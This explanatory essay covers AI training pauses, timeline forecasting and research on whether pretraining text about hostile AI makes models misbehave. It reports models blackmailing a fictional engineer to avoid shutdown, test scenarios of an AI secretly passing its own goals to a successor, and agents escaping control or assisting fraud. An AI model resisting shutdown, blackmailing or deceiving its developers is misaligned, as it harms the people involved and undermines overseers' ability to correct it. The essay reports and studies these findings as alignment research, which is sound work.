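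OpenAI's proposal on the same day also concerned the future and didn't stop any training. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved.

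This record and the failure of the 2023 letter suggest that forecasts alone rarely make companies stop. Companies had plenty of warnings in 2023 and kept going. Within a few months in 2026, they had evidence of rapid progress, examples of AI agents escaping control, and models that safety researchers could usefully study.

There may also have been financial reasons. Világgazdaság argues that slower development could help Anthropic's shareholders because so much of the company's computing budget goes on work that brings in no revenue. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language news report, cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would be good for AI companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells these companies chips, disagrees that the industry needs a slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of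 Amodei's essay, less than two weeks after the company went public. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and a major share index added them on the same day.

### How much a pause delays AI

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, both far shorter than the 12-year difference in the simple model. Amodei still calls six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months.

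A delay at one company may have little effect on when somebody first builds AGI. Suppose one company would build it in 30 months and its nearest rival in 31. If the first company loses six weeks, the rival finishes first and AGI arrives only one month later. If the rival was already ahead, the date doesn't change. UA.News also reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, which should make up for part of the lost time. But the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, which could slow it for longer than the pause does.

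Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI, says Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with exceptions for safety work. It adds that he presents Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

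The effect of such a wait depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, roughly what METR's investigation of Anthropic implied. If a new model would raise this to 2, the company loses only the difference while it waits:

| Speed of research with the new model | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
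| 2 times | 2 days | 14 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 75 days |

The rule would therefore hardly slow ordinary progress, but it would have a large effect if a new model suddenly made research much faster. UA.News reports that Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which seems fair.

A longer slowdown would probably need a law or an agreement between companies. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, the authorities might treat them as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. In early December 2026 the industry still had only voluntary measures, though Amodei had said that Anthropic would extend its delay if its security wasn't good enough by January.

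### Forecasting with and without a slowdown

Forecasters who expect their warnings to slow AI development can publish the date they would expect without a slowdown, but they will then look wrong if the warnings work. Publishing a later date that already allows for the slowdown may make people see less need for it. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by saying it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. But it doesn't give the probability of such a slowdown, and a critic could reasonably ask whether a six-week delay at one company counts.

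Two conditional probabilities would be more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 40% chance if no law or agreement holds back the largest training runs for six months or more, and a 10% chance if one does. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of such a restriction. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

A government deciding whether to act needs to know the 40% and the 10%, while an investor may care only about the 31%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, readers should judge her by the 10% if a restriction came into force. If no restriction did, she can't use an 11-day pause to explain why AGI hasn't arrived.

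## Predictions of hostile AI as training data

Forecasts about AI become part of the text that companies use to train AI models. That text includes scenarios such as AI 2027, long arguments about them, and decades of science fiction about murderous machines. Some researchers worry that models trained on it will learn to behave like the AIs it describes. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that an AI acts against its developers' intentions. The effect wouldn't change when AGI arrives, but it could help forecasts of how AI will behave come true.

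### From predicting text to playing a part

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To predict stories well, it must learn what different kinds of characters tend to do. The developer then trains it to respond as one character, a helpful AI assistant. This later training can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may do what AI characters usually do in its pretraining text.

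Suppose 30% of the AI characters in that text are hostile. Hostile ones resist being switched off 90% of the time, and friendly ones 5%. A model that simply imitated the text would resist with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

Suppose the situation reads like the opening of a thriller, and hostile AIs are four times as likely as friendly ones to appear in such a scene. The chance that the character is hostile rises to 63%, and the chance of resistance rises to about 59%. A model that is harmless in ordinary conversations could therefore be dangerous in dramatic ones.

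Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts online as TurnTrout, set out the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. The researchers who first tested the hypothesis also credit related earlier essays by the pseudonymous writer Janus, from 2022, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, from 2024. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the problem still "pretty hypothetical".

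### Models trained on different accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues published the first controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining*, in January 2026. They trained several language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading models, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

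One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI had a tempting chance to misbehave, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The AIs took the chance in one model's documents and turned it down in the other's. Other language models wrote the documents in the style of research papers, news articles, science fiction and other genres.

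The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from material about AI safety, including AI 2027, a scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to it. In the matching question, the model chooses between giving its own successor the goals its developers specified and secretly passing on its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 "article" questions. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they showed whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

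Some further models saw the invented documents only at the very end of pretraining. All the models then went through the same later training, on about two million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned option:

| Training text about AI | Article questions, before later training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
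|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Accounts of well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions they didn't cover. Adding them throughout lowered the rate on the article questions by 36 percentage points, and 22 points of that difference remained after the later training.

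The evidence on documents about misbehaving AI is much less consistent. Adding them throughout raised the misalignment rate by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After the later training, that model was *less* misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Yet adding a tenth as many of these documents at the end made the model clearly worse, and the harm lasted. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing matters so much.

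Removing text about AI comes closest to testing whether real discussion of AI does harm. It cut the rate on the article questions from 45% to 31%, but after later training the gap was only four points. The filter removed about 9% of the text, including anything that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, so the result can't show whether predictions of disaster did more harm than ordinary technology news. The experiment also didn't test the effect of adding real forecasts.

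Each version was trained only once because of the cost. The test also asked models to choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. The accounts of well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. After extra training on bad medical advice, for example, all four main models showed it. OLMo 3 7B, a public model of similar size, chose the misaligned option on 15% of the article questions without training on any of the invented documents. Its training differed in several ways, but ordinary methods can evidently produce a score close to the 13% in the table.

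### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a partial replication from March 2026, using a model about the size of its o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy learned from 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second from 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third from neither. All three then trained extensively on reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming, but had no safety training.

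On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on less similar tests. In five of seven chat-based tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. In the other two, the copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, and the copy trained on bad ones did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the one that had seen no extra documents. In tests where the model acted more independently, such as programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

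OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may draw the model's attention to misbehaviour, which helps it learn good behaviour later. That would also explain why Tice and colleagues' model with bad examples throughout ended up better than the ordinary one. It would count against the original hypothesis that a model imitates the characters it learns about. But OpenAI tried only one kind of document and says that 340 million tokens of it may have been too few.

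### What Anthropic blamed for blackmail

In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed this behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post on X quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Euronews put the claim more simply in its headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026).

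In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the later training as well as to the stories. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chats, so it didn't teach the model how to behave when working on its own with email and other tools. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had become attached to the name.

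The company then trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation calmly. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through further training, unlike most of the effects OpenAI measured. The results may differ because Anthropic's further training aimed at harmlessness while OpenAI's aimed at reasoning, or because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour in more depth.

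Still, the success of a remedy doesn't show what caused the problem. Anthropic did not report training a model without the hostile stories to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Another of its remedies contained no stories. It was a small set of conversations in which Claude advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, and it cut misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%. Hostile stories also don't obviously explain every failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer problems in leading models, including assisting fraud and mislabelling, which are not typical of science-fiction villains.

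The cause matters for anyone who treats such tests as evidence about the future. Many forecasters of catastrophe argue that an AI with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. If a model blackmails people because it is imitating text that makes this prediction, its behaviour doesn't independently confirm the argument. The blackmail would still be dangerous, whatever its cause.

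### How easily later training wins

Leading companies do far more later training than Tice and colleagues could afford, so it matters how much later training is needed to override what a model learned from documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained the largest on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning trading crews fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the fairest choice was also the cheapest. When the fairest and cheapest choices later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) instead favoured the cheapest crew over the fairest, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

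The result weakens both the case for good stories as a remedy and the case that bad ones do lasting harm. A model trained on documents about maximising profit was also easy to change, and its rate of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%. Documents had more influence where the later examples gave no guidance. For two charter rules that the examples never used, learning from the documents raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%. Similarly, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on first.

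Together, the experiments support a modest version of the hypothesis. What a model learns about AI characters can affect its behaviour, mostly in situations that resemble those in the text or that later training doesn't cover. There is little evidence so far that real predictions of hostile AI make leading models much more dangerous.

That could change as AI improves. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers behind *Teaching Claude Why*, who worries that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman. Web text contains many accounts of ordinary chatbots being useful, but the superhuman AIs it describes are much more often villains. Developers can't easily test weaker models to find out how a model will behave once it sees itself as superhuman.

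### Filtering, adding text or saying less

Companies could remove the worrying text before training, but a crude filter also removes much useful material, and a model that knows nothing about AI risk would be a poor assistant to people who study it. Tice and colleagues found that filtering added little once a model had seen accounts of well-behaved AI. After later training, filtering changed the misalignment rate by only two or three points, and whether the rate rose or fell depended on the instructions. They see a stronger case for removing specific information that could help a model evade control, such as details of how people monitor its reasoning.

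Adding accounts of well-behaved AI is more practical, since it leaves the rest of the text alone and works late in training. It lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues also tried rewriting classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a kind AI companion, but this worked much less well than documents about AIs facing serious temptations. Those documents taught good behaviour while often describing the harmful option and why the AI rejected it.

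A third option is to leave pretraining alone and improve the later stages of training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations and found that it also improved on subjects outside that training. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, later examples easily overrode documents, so companies would be unwise to rely on better stories alone.

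One author who worries about AI would achieve very little by no longer writing about it, though some people conclude that such authors should write less. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about misbehaving AI throughout training, roughly as much text as 40,000 long books, and this raised the misalignment rate by at most six points. A famous scenario has more influence than other texts of its length because thousands of other pages repeat it, but much of that text already exists and nobody can withdraw it.

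Withholding these predictions would also do harm. Governments and companies can't prepare for a danger nobody describes, and researchers can't correct mistakes in unpublished forecasts. If careful writers stopped discussing how AI might go wrong, training data would still include the films and novels, but it would contain fewer serious accounts of how to prevent such failures. AI companies are much better placed than writers to deal with the problem, because they choose what their models learn from and can test the result.
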